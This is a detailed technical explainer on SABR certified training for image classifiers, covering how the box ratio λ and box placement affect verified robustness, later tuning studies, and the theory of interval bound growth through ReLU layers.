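The training loss affects the final certificate only through the weights it produces. SABR's published code saves the trained network in a format that the verifier MN-BaB can read, and a separate command runs the certification. The verifier needs the weights, a test image with its label, and ε, but not λ, the attack or the training loss. A proof that covers the whole ball is therefore valid regardless of how the weights were chosen.

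Later work also separates training from verification. Kaulen and colleagues verify their final networks with αβ-CROWN, another complete verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They verify at the target ε even when they trained with a larger one. De Palma and colleagues first try IBP and CROWN, which are fast, and run branch and bound only on inputs where both fail.

The two-peak network shows what happens when training has overlooked a peak. Suppose training has lowered the first output weight from 2 to 0.5, so that

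m = −1 + 0.5·ReLU(x′) + 5·ReLU(−x′ − 0.5).

The right peak is now −0.5. If the attack goes right, the SABR loss at λ = 0.1 is 0.47, below ln 2, but the left peak is still 1.5. A complete verifier can split the problem on the second hidden unit:

- With the unit off, x′ is at least −0.5 and the margin is at most −0.5.
- With the unit on, x′ is at most −0.5 and the margin reaches 1.5 at x′ = −1.

The verifier returns x′ = −1 as a counterexample, so the image doesn't count towards certified accuracy. If training later finds the left peak and lowers the weight from 5 to 1.5, that peak falls to −0.25. The margin is then negative at both peaks, and the verifier proves robustness. IBP alone would still be inconclusive, because its bound on the full ball is −1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25.

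An error in the training loss can therefore leave a network with fewer proofs, but it can't create a false one if the verifier is sound and correctly implemented. This guarantee doesn't make proofs easy to find. PGD training also uses an unsound loss, and its networks are very hard to certify.

### What a low training loss proves

IBP training provides a guarantee that SABR gives up. If the IBP loss on a training image is below ln 2, the network with its current weights is robust on the whole ball around that image. The worst-case loss must be low when an upper bound on it is low, but lowering the bound does not always lower the loss. In the earlier network with two identical hidden units, for example, new output weights lowered IBP's bound while the true maximum stayed the same. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025), a paper on networks that compress and reconstruct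 data, is therefore not strictly correct in stating that minimizing an upper bound "provably reduces the worst-case loss".

Without shrinking, a SABR loss below ln 2 proves only that the network classifies every input in the small box correctly, and that box may fill almost none of the ball. With shrinking, it doesn't prove even that. In principle, a trained network could have a low SABR loss on every training image and be robust on none of them. A high SABR loss doesn't prove that a network isn't robust either. For example, at λ = 0.5, SABR's bound for the network with two identical units is +1, although that network is robust.

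Negative margin bounds on the small box would not prove robustness over the full region, even if the attack always found the input with the highest cross-entropy. Suppose there are two wrong classes, whose margins are both −0.1 at one input, and 0.1 and −5 at a second. The network misclassifies only the second input, but the first has the higher loss, 1.03 against 0.75. The attack would therefore choose the first input, and both margin bounds on a small enough box around it would be negative.

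Giving up a sound training loss also makes the final proofs take longer. IBP can often certify an IBP-trained network by itself, while SABR networks depend more on branch and bound. In experiments by Kaulen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, complete verification averaged 52 seconds per image for SABR networks and 7 for IBP networks. This also matters outside the benchmark, because each certificate covers only the ball around one image, so every new image needs another run of the verifier. Without a known label, that run can show only that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball.

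## How are the size and position of the box chosen?

Researchers choose the box ratio λ by experiment, since no formula gives it. They train networks with several values, verify the results and keep the value that gives the accuracies they prefer. They don't need to search for the box's position, because the attack sets a new one for every image, but they do have to decide how strong the attack is and how far from the image it may go.

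### The original values of λ

Müller and colleagues used a separate λ for each combination of dataset and radius. The last column gives the resulting box radius for pixels at least ε away from black and white:

| Dataset | ε | λ | Box radius r |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.2/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.7 | 5.6/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.4/255 |

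On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger ε is paired with the larger λ, so the box grows faster than the ball. On CIFAR-10, ε rises fourfold from the smaller setting to the larger, while r rises 28-fold. This pattern doesn't hold across datasets. TinyImageNet has half the ε of the smaller CIFAR-10 setting but four times its λ.

Kaulen and colleagues list the SABR paper among the many that don't disclose how the researchers tuned their settings or what they tuned them for. Trying out a value takes a lot of computation, because it requires training and verifying another network. Software defaults don't help with the choice either. In CTRAIN, λ defaults to 0.2 in the model wrapper and 0.4 in the underlying training function, whatever the dataset.

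### The best λ depends on the verifier

Müller and colleagues trained a series of CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 0.0125 to 1 and tested each on the first 1,000 test images. They used three verifiers. Box is IBP applied to the finished network over the full ball, DeepPoly uses the linear bounds described earlier, and MN-BaB adds branch and bound. They also attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD from five random starts. These are the trends they report:

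| Measure | Change as λ falls from 1 |
|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | rises |
| Accuracy under attack | rises |
| Certified accuracy with Box | falls quickly |
| Certified accuracy with DeepPoly | falls more slowly than with Box |
| Certified accuracy with MN-BaB | rises at first, then falls |

The choice of verifier made little difference at λ = 1, which is IBP training, but a large difference at smaller values, so the best λ depends on the verifier. If Box is the only verifier that is practical to run, λ should be at or near 1. With MN-BaB, reducing λ increases both the network's accuracy and the number of certified images, up to a point.

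The Box verifier does badly at small λ even though SABR trains with the same rules, because training applies them to the small box and the verifier applies them to the whole ball. Training at λ = 1 lowers the bound that the verifier computes, while training at a small λ may leave it high.

DeepPoly's linear bounds reduce this problem but remain inexact for unstable ReLUs, which only MN-BaB splits into cases. Müller and colleagues suggest that the extra accuracy at small λ may rely on complex interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB captures.

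The SABR paper attributes the eventual fall in MN-BaB's certified accuracy to too little regularization. Accuracy under attack keeps rising as λ decreases, so the fall probably occurs because MN-BaB cannot finish its proofs, not because the networks are less robust. But the attack may have missed adversarial examples, so the sweep doesn't rule out a real loss of robustness.

The difference between verifiers can be large. Kaulen and colleagues later retrained SABR with its original settings and verified the networks with CROWN, which is mathematically identical to DeepPoly. At ε = 2/255, where λ is 0.1, CROWN certified 46.3% of the test images, while Müller and colleagues had reported 62.8% with MN-BaB. At ε = 8/255, where λ is 0.7, the figures were 34.5% and 35.1%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of λ, because the networks came from different code and ε changes along with λ. But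 the standard accuracies were within a point of the originals, and the gap was smaller at the larger λ, as in the sweep.

Network width also matters. Müller and colleagues repeated the sweep on a version of CNN7 with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, and the trends were stronger. They say this is because narrow networks are easier to over-regularize. A λ tuned on one architecture may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same dataset.

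The verifier's time limit seems to matter less. Kaulen and colleagues compared limits of 100 and 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and found that the same settings performed best in most cases, although the verifier certified more images with the longer limit. At 2/255, the shorter limit cut the total verification time for their SABR networks from 1,585 hours to 227. A researcher can therefore choose λ with a short limit and use the long one only for the final results.

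### Moving the box

To find out how much the position matters, Müller and colleagues kept λ at 0.05 and changed only the way they placed the box. They trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 without ReLU shrinking and tested each network on the first 1,000 test images:

| Position of the box | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At the PGD point, clipped into the ball (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
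| Centred on the clean image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| At a random place in the ball | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| At the result of a one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| At the PGD point, allowed to protrude | 80.0% | 61.9% |

Centring the box on the clean image cut certified accuracy by more than half. With λ = 0.05, a centred box is the original ball shrunk to a twentieth of its radius. This variant therefore amounts to IBP training for ε = 0.1/255, so training never includes the larger changes that the verifier later has to cover.

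Random placement did hardly better, although a random point usually lies much further from the clean image. The reason is that random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel. Suppose that the margin is linear near some image and that all 3,072 coordinates have weights of the same size a, some positive and some negative. The worst perturbation moves each coordinate by ε in the harmful direction and raises the margin by 3,072aε. The three placements compare as follows:

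- A centred box allows for a rise of 5% of that amount, because its radius is 0.05ε.
- A random centre typically shifts the margin up or down by about 30aε, or 1% of the worst rise. With the box's own 5% added, the bound usually allows for 4% to 6%.
- An attack moves the centre by 0.95ε in the harmful direction on every coordinate. This accounts for 95% of the worst rise, and the box adds the remaining 5%.

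The bound is exact for the attacked box and far too low for the other two. Real networks are not linear, but the example explains why random and centred boxes gave such similar results. It also fits the higher standard accuracy of the networks trained with them, since training on easier inputs constrains a network less. The ablation doesn't include accuracy under attack, so we can't tell whether these two networks are less robust or only harder to verify.

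The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. It starts at the clean image and moves every coordinate by 0.95ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which puts the box in a corner of the ball. In the linear example, this is the worst corner. One step provides most of the benefit of eight steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with one step had 28 fewer certified images out of 1,000 than the network trained with eight. By Mao and colleagues' estimate of training time, a batch with one attack step would take less than a third as long as a batch with eight.

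In the last variant, Müller and colleagues left out the clipping, so the box could extend up to 0.05ε beyond the ball. This raised the number of certified images by nine and the number of misclassified clean images by four. They interpret the change as slightly stronger regularization. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they report only one run of each variant. Kaulen and colleagues later measured standard deviations of up to half a percentage point between runs that differed only in random seed, and using a sample of 1,000 images adds more noise. The drop of more than 30 points for centred and random boxes is far too large to be noise.

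Müller and colleagues also took trained IBP and SABR networks and compared the IBP loss of boxes around clean images with that of boxes around adversarial examples. The adversarial boxes had the higher loss, especially when the boxes were small, but the difference was minor compared with the differences between training methods. This is compatible with the ablation because the IBP and SABR networks, unlike those trained on centred or random boxes, had already trained against harmful perturbations. IBP did so by covering the whole ball and SABR by attacking, so an attack could no longer raise their loss by much.

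### Tuning all the settings together

Müller and colleagues published one λ per benchmark. A smaller λ can raise standard accuracy while lowering certified accuracy, and a single value doesn't show this trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for a Pareto front, the set of configurations for which no other configuration has a higher accuracy of one kind without a lower accuracy of the other. They tuned λ together with the rest of the training recipe, including the learning rate, the optimizer, the ℓ1 penalty, the training schedule and the attack.

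Their search used Bayesian optimization. A statistical model predicts both accuracies from the settings already tried, and the program then trains a network with the settings that should improve the front most. They ran 100 trials with each of three random seeds for every method and benchmark. They also set minimum accuracies, such as 60% standard and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, to avoid wasting trials on networks too inaccurate to be useful.

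Two of the tuned settings change what λ refers to. The training factor multiplies the target ε, so the network trains on a larger ball than the verifier later checks. The attack factor then multiplies the training ε to give the radius in which the attack may search. Kaulen and colleagues list three SABR configurations per benchmark, one from each end of the front and one from the middle:

| Benchmark | Place on the front | λ | Training factor | Attack factor | Attack steps |
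|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | highest standard accuracy | 0.012 | 1.144 | 2.64 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | middle | 0.012 | 1.547 | 2.85 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | highest certified accuracy | 0.029 | 1.527 | 2.934 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | highest standard accuracy | 0.305 | 1.457 | 2.71 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | middle | 0.336 | 1.481 | 2.736 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | highest certified accuracy | 0.5 | 1 | 1.345 | 5 |
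| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | highest standard accuracy | 0.001 | 1.463 | 1.783 | 2 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | middle | 0.001 | 1.267 | 2.285 | 5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | highest certified accuracy | 0.002 | 1.777 | 2.721 | 8 |

Every λ in the table is below the original value for the same benchmark. The difference is largest on TinyImageNet, where λ drops from 0.4 to 0.002 or less. Of the three configurations for each benchmark, the one with the highest certified accuracy has the largest λ, as expected from the trade-off. Two of the configurations at 8/255 use a single attack step, which is consistent with the good result of the one-step attack in the ablation.

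Kaulen and colleagues searched λ values from 0.001 to 0.5. Two of the TinyImageNet configurations are at the lower limit, to the three decimals given, and one of the CIFAR-10 configurations at 8/255 is at the upper limit, so better values may lie outside the range. The range also excludes the original λ of 0.7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.6 for MNIST at ε = 0.3, although Kaulen and colleagues write that their ranges include all values from earlier work. Excluding 0.7 may have slightly reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the highest certified accuracy among their SABR networks was 34.96%, compared with 35.13% for the original network.

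At the lower limit, λ = 0.001, the box is close to a single point. The search didn't include λ = 0, which would be adversarial training with the same schedule, penalties and enlarged radii, so it's unclear how much the box itself contributes on TinyImageNet. PGD training produced almost no certifiable CIFAR-10 networks in the earlier benchmark by Mao and colleagues, but that benchmark used different settings.

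Running a complete verifier throughout the search would have taken too long, so Kaulen and colleagues counted only the images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify, and ran a complete verifier on the selected networks afterwards. To check this approximation, they ranked the networks on each front by both measures and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree completely. For SABR it was 0.84 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 0.67 at 2/255 and only 0.39 on TinyImageNet, based on seven to twelve networks each.

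In the sweep by Müller and colleagues, the best λ was larger when networks were verified with DeepPoly than with MN-BaB. Using CROWN as a substitute should therefore have pushed the search towards larger boxes, so it can't explain why the selected boxes are so small. A likelier reason is that the search also selected for standard accuracy and that other settings could make up for a small box.

The third decimal of these values means little. Kaulen and colleagues trained each candidate only once during the search, so a lucky run could put a configuration on the front. When they retrained the selected configurations with three seeds, some were worse than others on both accuracies. They also used the test set to select configurations, a practice they call common but clearly problematic.

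### When the attack leaves the ball

An attack factor above 1 lets the attack search beyond the training ball, and the position of the small box then depends on the program. The configuration with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 shows how much this can matter. In units of the target ε, its training ball extends to 1.53, its attack may go as far as 1.53 × 2.934 = 4.48, and its box radius is 0.029 × 1.53 = 0.044. For a coordinate that the attack pushes as far as it can go, the two options described earlier give very different boxes:

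- If the box stays with the attack point, it covers the range from 4.39ε to 4.48ε.
- If the program clips the box back into the training ball, it covers the range from 1.44ε to 1.53ε.

Both boxes lie entirely outside the ball that the verifier checks. The first is also far outside the training ball, so the network has to be robust to much larger changes than in the second case.

Kaulen and colleagues don't say which of the two their program does. The code in CTRAIN's documentation clips the centre so that the box fits inside whatever region the attack searched. If that region were enlarged, this rule would leave the box near the attack point, as in the first case.

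But the enlarged region doesn't seem to reach that part of the code. CTRAIN's training loop computes it and passes it to the loss function as *pgd_ptb*, an extra argument that the loss function accepts but doesn't use. The loss function passes on only the training ε, so both the attack and the box stay in the training ball. If the documented functions are used together, the attack factor has no effect.

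This doesn't establish what happened in the 2026 experiments, because Kaulen and colleagues ran version 0.4.2 and the documentation doesn't state which version of the code it reproduces. They also identified the attack factor as an important setting for SABR. This is only moderate evidence that the factor worked, since an analysis of a few hundred noisy training runs can attribute importance to an irrelevant setting. The position of the box in these configurations remains uncertain.

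### Which settings matter most?

To find which settings had the most influence, Kaulen and colleagues used fANOVA, which divides the variation in predicted accuracy among the settings. For example, a score of 0.4 for λ would mean that λ accounts for 40% of that variation. They computed separate scores for standard and certified accuracy.

λ was highly important on every benchmark, and they call it extremely effective at controlling the trade-off. The number of attack steps and the attack factor were also highly important, and the training factor was another strong influence. They also link the better results to the length of the phase in which ε rises to its final value. Longer phases helped on CIFAR-10 and shorter ones on TinyImageNet. The listed configurations use 102 to 147 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 25 to 44 on TinyImageNet, while Müller and colleagues used 80 on both.

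A high score means that a setting made a large difference within the range searched. It doesn't show which value is best, and it depends on how wide the range was. The largest λ in the search was 500 times the smallest, while the largest attack factor was three times the smallest, so λ had more room to affect the results. The search also measured certified accuracy with incomplete verifiers. Certified accuracy under such verifiers falls steadily as λ shrinks, but under MN-BaB, a complete verifier, it rises before it falls. λ's score for certified accuracy could therefore be quite different if a complete verifier were used.

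Kaulen and colleagues also stress that the settings interact, and they tested this on MTL-IBP, a related method whose loss is a weighted sum of the attack's loss and the IBP loss on the full ball. They trained networks with 20 values of the weight, keeping the other settings as MTL-IBP's inventors had published them. On CIFAR-10, this produced about as good a front as the joint search at 8/255, but at 2/255 the joint search found some better networks. They did not repeat the test with SABR, so it's unknown how much of SABR's improvement would have come from tuning λ alone.

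### Why λ values from different recipes are hard to compare

The original λ of 0.1 and the 2026 value of 0.029 are both for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and they suggest that the newer box is less than a third as wide. But CTRAIN applies λ to the enlarged training ε. Multiplying λ by the training factor gives the box radius as a share of the target ε, which is a fairer comparison:

| Benchmark | Original recipe | 2026 configurations |
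|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.014 to 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.0013 to 0.0036 |

The newer boxes are still smaller after this correction, but by less. At 2/255, the widest of them is a little under half as wide as the original.

The correction doesn't account for the box's position. For a coordinate that the attack pushes to the edge, the original box at 2/255 runs from 0.8ε to ε. The 2026 box with λ = 0.029 starts at 1.44ε or further out, depending on how the program handles the larger attack. The 2026 box is narrower, so IBP adds less error, but the inputs it contains are further from the clean image. A smaller λ therefore doesn't necessarily constrain the network less.

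The original recipe for this benchmark also shrinks the intervals of unstable ReLUs. Kaulen and colleagues write that a larger attack radius has a similar effect, since it shifts the emphasis from the certified loss to the adversarial loss. This reasoning suits methods such as MTL-IBP, which add the two losses. SABR has only one loss. Shrinking tends to reduce it by lowering the bound on a given box, while a larger attack radius tends to increase it by moving the box to where the loss is higher. Both changes increase the share of the loss that comes from the attack point rather than the width of the box, but there's no reason to expect that a given amount of shrinking could replace a given attack factor at the same λ.

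Other parts of the recipe can also make up for a small box. The ℓ1 penalty in the listed TinyImageNet configurations is 6 to 12 times as strong as in the original recipe. Both recipes use the early penalty by Shi and colleagues, part of which limits the growth of IBP's boxes. The original recipe computes this penalty on the small boxes, but the documented training loop in CTRAIN computes it on the full training ball. Even with λ = 0.001, the penalty would then still push the network toward tight IBP bounds over a large region while ε is rising. If the 2026 experiments used the same rule, this could help explain how such tiny boxes produced networks that a verifier can certify.

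Müller and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet images cropped to 56 by 56 pixels, while Kaulen and colleagues used 64 by 64. Kaulen and colleagues also used batches of 512 images instead of the original 128 to make full use of their graphics cards, although they had seen in preliminary experiments that large batches hurt certified training. Anyone who copies a λ from either group's recipe should also copy the other settings or tune λ again.

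## Why does a smaller box constrain the network less?

In the sweep over λ, smaller boxes gave higher standard accuracy. Müller and colleagues explain this by splitting the bound on the margin into one part that depends on the centre of the box and another that depends on its width. They argue that as the input box shrinks, the width at the network's output shrinks faster, so a small reduction in λ can remove a lot of regularization.

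### Splitting the margin bound

Write cᵢ and δᵢ for the centre and radius of IBP's interval for margin i. The loss is then

SABR loss = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(cᵢ + δᵢ)).

Müller and colleagues call the centre the accuracy term and the radius the robustness term. Let M be the largest of the sums cᵢ + δᵢ and n the number of classes. When M is above 0,

M < SABR loss < M + ln n.

The lower limit always holds, because exp M is one of the terms in the sum. The upper limit needs M to be above 0, so that none of the n terms inside the logarithm exceeds exp M. With two classes and M = −3, for example, the loss is 0.05 but M + ln n is −2.31. On CIFAR-10, ln n is 2.3, so M approximates the loss well when M is 20 but poorly when M is 1. Images with a high M dominate the total loss, which is why Müller and colleagues concentrate on them.

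The accuracy term is close to the network's margin at the centre of the small box. Linear layers and stable ReLUs map the centre of one interval exactly to the centre of the next, but an unstable ReLU shifts the centre upward. For example, a ReLU maps the interval [−1, 3], whose centre is 1, to [0, 3], whose centre is 1.5, even though it leaves the number 1 unchanged. Few ReLUs are unstable in networks trained with IBP or SABR, so the total shift is small.

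Despite its name, the accuracy term does not measure accuracy on clean images, because the small box lies around an attack point. The network with two identical hidden units shows what happens to both terms. Its small box is [1 − 2λ, 1], which gives the margin a centre of −1 − λ and a radius of 5λ:

| λ | Accuracy term | Robustness term | Margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

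Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 moves the centre of the box towards the worst input, which raises the accuracy term by 0.9. But the robustness term falls by 4.5, so the bound is much lower overall.

The loss depends only on the sum of the two terms, so lowering the radius by 0.1 has the same effect as lowering the centre by 0.1. A change of weights that worsens the margin at the centre therefore still reduces the loss if it shrinks the radius by more. Müller and colleagues expect such conflicts to be common, because a network that is robust to small changes has to ignore fine detail in the image, and some of that detail helps with classification. When the radius is already small, shrinking it can lower the loss by less, so training can give more weight to accuracy.

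The robustness term includes both the margin's real variation and IBP's overestimation. In the example, the margin varies by λ on either side of its centre, and IBP adds another 4λ. The theory is about the total, whereas propagation tightness is a ratio of box sizes that stays the same if every weight doubles, as Mao and colleagues point out.

### How layers change the size of a box

Müller and colleagues define a layer's growth rate as the mean radius of its outputs divided by the radius of its inputs. If all inputs to a linear layer have the same radius, IBP computes each output's radius by multiplying that radius by the ℓ1 norm of the output's row in the weight matrix, which is the sum of the row's absolute values. In the example, the output weights 3 and −2 give a growth rate of 5, whatever the size of the box.

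In a ReLU layer, the growth rate can depend on the size of the box. If a unit's input interval has centre c and radius δ, its output interval has radius

- 0 if the unit is off throughout the interval (c ≤ −δ),
- (c + δ)/2 if it is unstable (−δ < c < δ),
- δ if it is on throughout (c ≥ δ).

The mean over a layer depends on where the centres lie. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, assumed that the centres are symmetric around 0, so a centre at z is as likely as one at −z. If z is larger than δ, the unit at z is on and the unit at −z is off, with output radii of δ and 0. If z is smaller than δ, both units are unstable, with output radii of (δ + z)/2 and (δ − z)/2. The average is δ/2 in both cases, so the growth rate is exactly one half for a box of any size.

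Shi and colleagues used this result to design the initial weights that SABR later adopted. A linear layer with n inputs and a ReLU layer together multiply the average radius by n/2 times the mean absolute weight. With Xavier initialization, a standard way to choose starting weights, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. They instead set the spread of the initial weights so that the factor is 1.

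Training breaks the symmetry. A unit that is off throughout the box passes on an interval of width zero, so IBP training tends to switch units off. In CIFAR-10 networks that Shi and colleagues trained at ε = 8/255, 90.6% of units were off throughout the ball and 7.4% were on. Batch normalization, which moves the centres back towards 0, changed these figures to 75.9% and 21.3%. Most centres were therefore still negative, which is the case Müller and colleagues analyse.

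### Why the mean radius can grow faster than linearly

Write R(δ) for the mean output radius of a ReLU layer whose inputs all have radius δ. Let P be the share of centres in a given range and p their density at a given point. Lemma A.1 of the SABR paper gives the slope of R and the rate at which the slope changes:

R′(δ) = ½ P(−δ < c < δ) + P(c > δ)

R″(δ) = ½ [ p(−δ) − p(δ) ]

The slope follows from the list of output radii. If δ rises slightly, the output radius rises by the same amount for a unit that is on, by half that amount for an unstable unit, and not at all for a unit that is off.

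As the box grows, more units become unstable. A unit with its centre at −δ was off, so its contribution to the slope rises from 0 to ½, while a unit with its centre at δ was on, so its contribution falls from 1 to ½. The slope increases if more of the units becoming unstable were off than on.

Theorem 4.1 covers distributions in which p(−z) is larger than p(z) for every positive z. R″ is then always positive, and R grows faster than linearly. For any larger radius δ′,

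R(δ′) > R(δ) + (δ′ − δ) R′(δ).

Since R is 0 when δ is 0, halving the input radius reduces the mean output radius by more than half.

Müller and colleagues work out the case in which the density has one constant value on the negative side and a lower one on the positive side. Suppose it is 0.8 between −1 and 0 and 0.2 between 0 and 1, so that four fifths of the centres are negative. For δ up to 1, the share of unstable units is 0.8δ + 0.2δ = δ, and the share of units that are on is 0.2(1 − δ). The lemma then gives

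R′(δ) = ½δ + 0.2(1 − δ) = 0.2 + 0.3δ,

and therefore

R(δ) = 0.15δ² + 0.2δ.

| Input radius δ | Mean output radius R | Growth rate R/δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0215 | 0.215 |
| 0.5 | 0.1375 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Increasing the input radius tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, makes the mean output radius about 16 times larger. With symmetric centres, it would be exactly ten times larger.

The effect is stronger when a larger share of the centres is negative. Müller and colleagues also plot the mean output radius for centres that follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, so that only about 2% are positive. The same tenfold increase in the input radius then multiplies the mean output radius by about 42.

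When the box is very small, almost no units are unstable, and the growth rate equals the share of units that are on. As the box becomes very large, almost every unit becomes unstable, and the growth rate approaches one half. In the worked case, the rate can rise from 0.2 to 0.5, so the layer's output box can be at most 2.5 times as large as it would be under proportional growth.

### From one layer to a whole network

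Müller and colleagues multiply the growth rates of a network's layers to get the growth rate of the whole network. This product rises exponentially with the number of layers, and the gains from the individual ReLU layers compound. CNN7 has six ReLU layers. Suppose that each had the centre distribution from the worked case, and that the linear layer after each one multiplied every radius by 1/0.35, so that a box of radius 1 kept its size. An input box of radius 0.1 would then be 16 times smaller than the box of radius 1 after one ReLU layer, 27 times smaller after two and about 240 times smaller after six.

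A real network doesn't meet these conditions, so the compounding is plausible but unproven. The theorem covers a single ReLU layer with a fixed distribution of centres. In later layers, the centres depend on the size of the box because unstable ReLUs shift them. Units in the same layer also have intervals of different widths, and the next layer may give the wide ones more weight. Even in a single layer, the theorem requires negative centres to be more common than positive ones at every distance from 0, not just overall.

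The theorem compares boxes of different sizes in the same network, so it doesn't predict how training with another λ would change the weights. It explains why a smaller box constrains the weights less at a given moment in training. This makes higher standard accuracy in the finished network likely but doesn't prove it.

Müller and colleagues go further and write that the regularization falls "empirically even exponentially" as λ decreases. This describes measured curves and doesn't follow from the theorem. The size of the boxes can't fall exactly exponentially, because IBP only takes weighted sums and clips numbers at 0. For a single image and a fixed centre, the output radius is therefore a piecewise linear function of λ, which can at most resemble an exponential over some range.

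### Loss curves over box size

Müller and colleagues compared a network trained by IBP with one trained by SABR at λ = 0.05, both on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Their main result for this radius uses a different SABR network. They placed boxes of increasing size around the clean images and computed the IBP loss for each box.

As expected, the SABR network had a much higher loss than the IBP network on the full ball. At the box sizes used in training, 5% of the ball's radius for SABR and the full radius for IBP, the SABR network had the lower loss. Its training loss was also much closer to its loss on clean images. A small difference between these two losses means a small robustness term in the decomposition, so SABR had more freedom to fit the clean images. Its clean loss was much lower than IBP's.

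For both networks, the loss rose faster than linearly with the size of the box, and Müller and colleagues describe the rise as exponential. When they recomputed the losses with DeepPoly's tighter bounds, the losses were much lower than with IBP for the SABR network but no lower for the IBP network. IBP training had apparently left almost no error for tighter bounds to remove, which Müller and colleagues regard as another sign of over-regularization.

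The loss of a PGD-trained network, by contrast, grew only slightly faster than linearly. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the network's many unstable ReLUs, especially in the later layers. This agrees with the lemma, since R has a slope of about one half and hardly curves once nearly all units are unstable. Faster-than-linear growth therefore depends on training that leaves many units off and few unstable, and it should be absent at initialization, when the centres are symmetric.

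The curves are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, because they show the loss and not the radius. Cross-entropy is itself curved. When a margin bound m is well below 0, ln(1 + eᵐ) is close to eᵐ, so a steady rise in the bound produces an exponential rise in the loss. The network with two identical hidden units is an example. For a box of radius λ around the clean input, the radius of the margin is 5λ, in exact proportion to the box, and the bound is −2 + 5λ:

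| λ | Margin radius | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.05 |

The loss more than doubles with each of the first two steps, although no box in this network grows faster than linearly. Some of the curvature that Müller and colleagues measured probably has the same cause, at least for images with negative margin bounds. The PGD network's loss curves less because its bounds are so loose that most are probably far above 0, where cross-entropy is almost linear. A plot of the margin's radius against λ would have tested the theorem more directly.

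In the same small network, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 made the push against harmless cancellation about 27 times weaker. The smaller radius accounts for a factor of 10, and the flatter slope of cross-entropy at the lower bound accounts for a further factor of 2.7. Smaller boxes would therefore constrain a network less even if boxes always grew in proportion to their starting size. Theorem 4.1 gives a reason to expect a larger effect in networks where most units are off.

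### Do the gradients point towards accuracy?

If the robustness term is smaller, an update that lowers the SABR loss should also do more to lower the ordinary loss. Müller and colleagues tested this on the same two networks. For each one, they computed the gradient of its own training loss with respect to the weights, and then the gradients of the cross-entropy on clean images and on adversarial examples. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. These are the averages over the test set:

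| Cosine similarity with the gradient on | IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|
| clean images | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| adversarial examples | 0.80 | 0.91 |

For a small step of fixed length, the cosine is the fraction of the largest possible reduction in clean loss that the step achieves. A step along the SABR gradient therefore lowers the clean loss about 81% as much as the best step of that length, and a step along the IBP gradient about 56% as much.

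The result fits the theory, but the comparison involves two different networks as well as two different losses, so part of the difference could come from the weights each network ended up with. Computing both training gradients on the same network would have separated these effects. The high similarity between SABR's gradient and the adversarial one also follows largely from the method's design, since the SABR loss becomes the loss at the attack point as λ approaches 0. Closer alignment is not always better, because PGD training follows the adversarial gradient exactly, yet verifiers can prove almost nothing about the networks it produces.

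### Active and unstable ReLUs

Müller and colleagues also counted how many ReLUs were on, off or unstable in each network, averaging over all layers and test images. The first column of figures below is for single inputs, where no unit can be unstable. The others are for the whole ball, with IBP supplying the interval of each unit. All figures are percentages:

| Training | On at a single input | On throughout the ball | Off throughout the ball | Unstable |
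|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2 | 25.6 | 73.2 | 1.18 |
| SABR | 35.9 | 34.3 | 62.0 | 3.67 |
| PGD | 36.5 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 65.5 |

The SABR network has almost as many active units at a single input as the PGD network, and 37% more than the IBP network. It has three times as many unstable units as the IBP network, so a complete verifier has more cases to consider, but far fewer than the PGD network. CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10. If the averages held in every layer, about 2,700 of them would be unstable with IBP training, 8,400 with SABR and 150,000 with PGD.

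The figure for PGD may be much too high, because IBP can classify a unit as unstable when no input in the ball changes its state. Mao and colleagues' benchmark avoided this problem by sampling 50 perturbations of each image and counting the units that switched, which can only undercount. For networks from certified training, the result was very close to IBP's count, so the figures of 1.18% and 3.67% are probably about right. Adversarially trained networks still had more unstable units, but by a smaller margin. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the share with IBP training was about a third of the share with EDAC, an adversarial training method. The datasets and methods differ, so the two comparisons can't be combined, but much of the 65.5% could be due to IBP's error.

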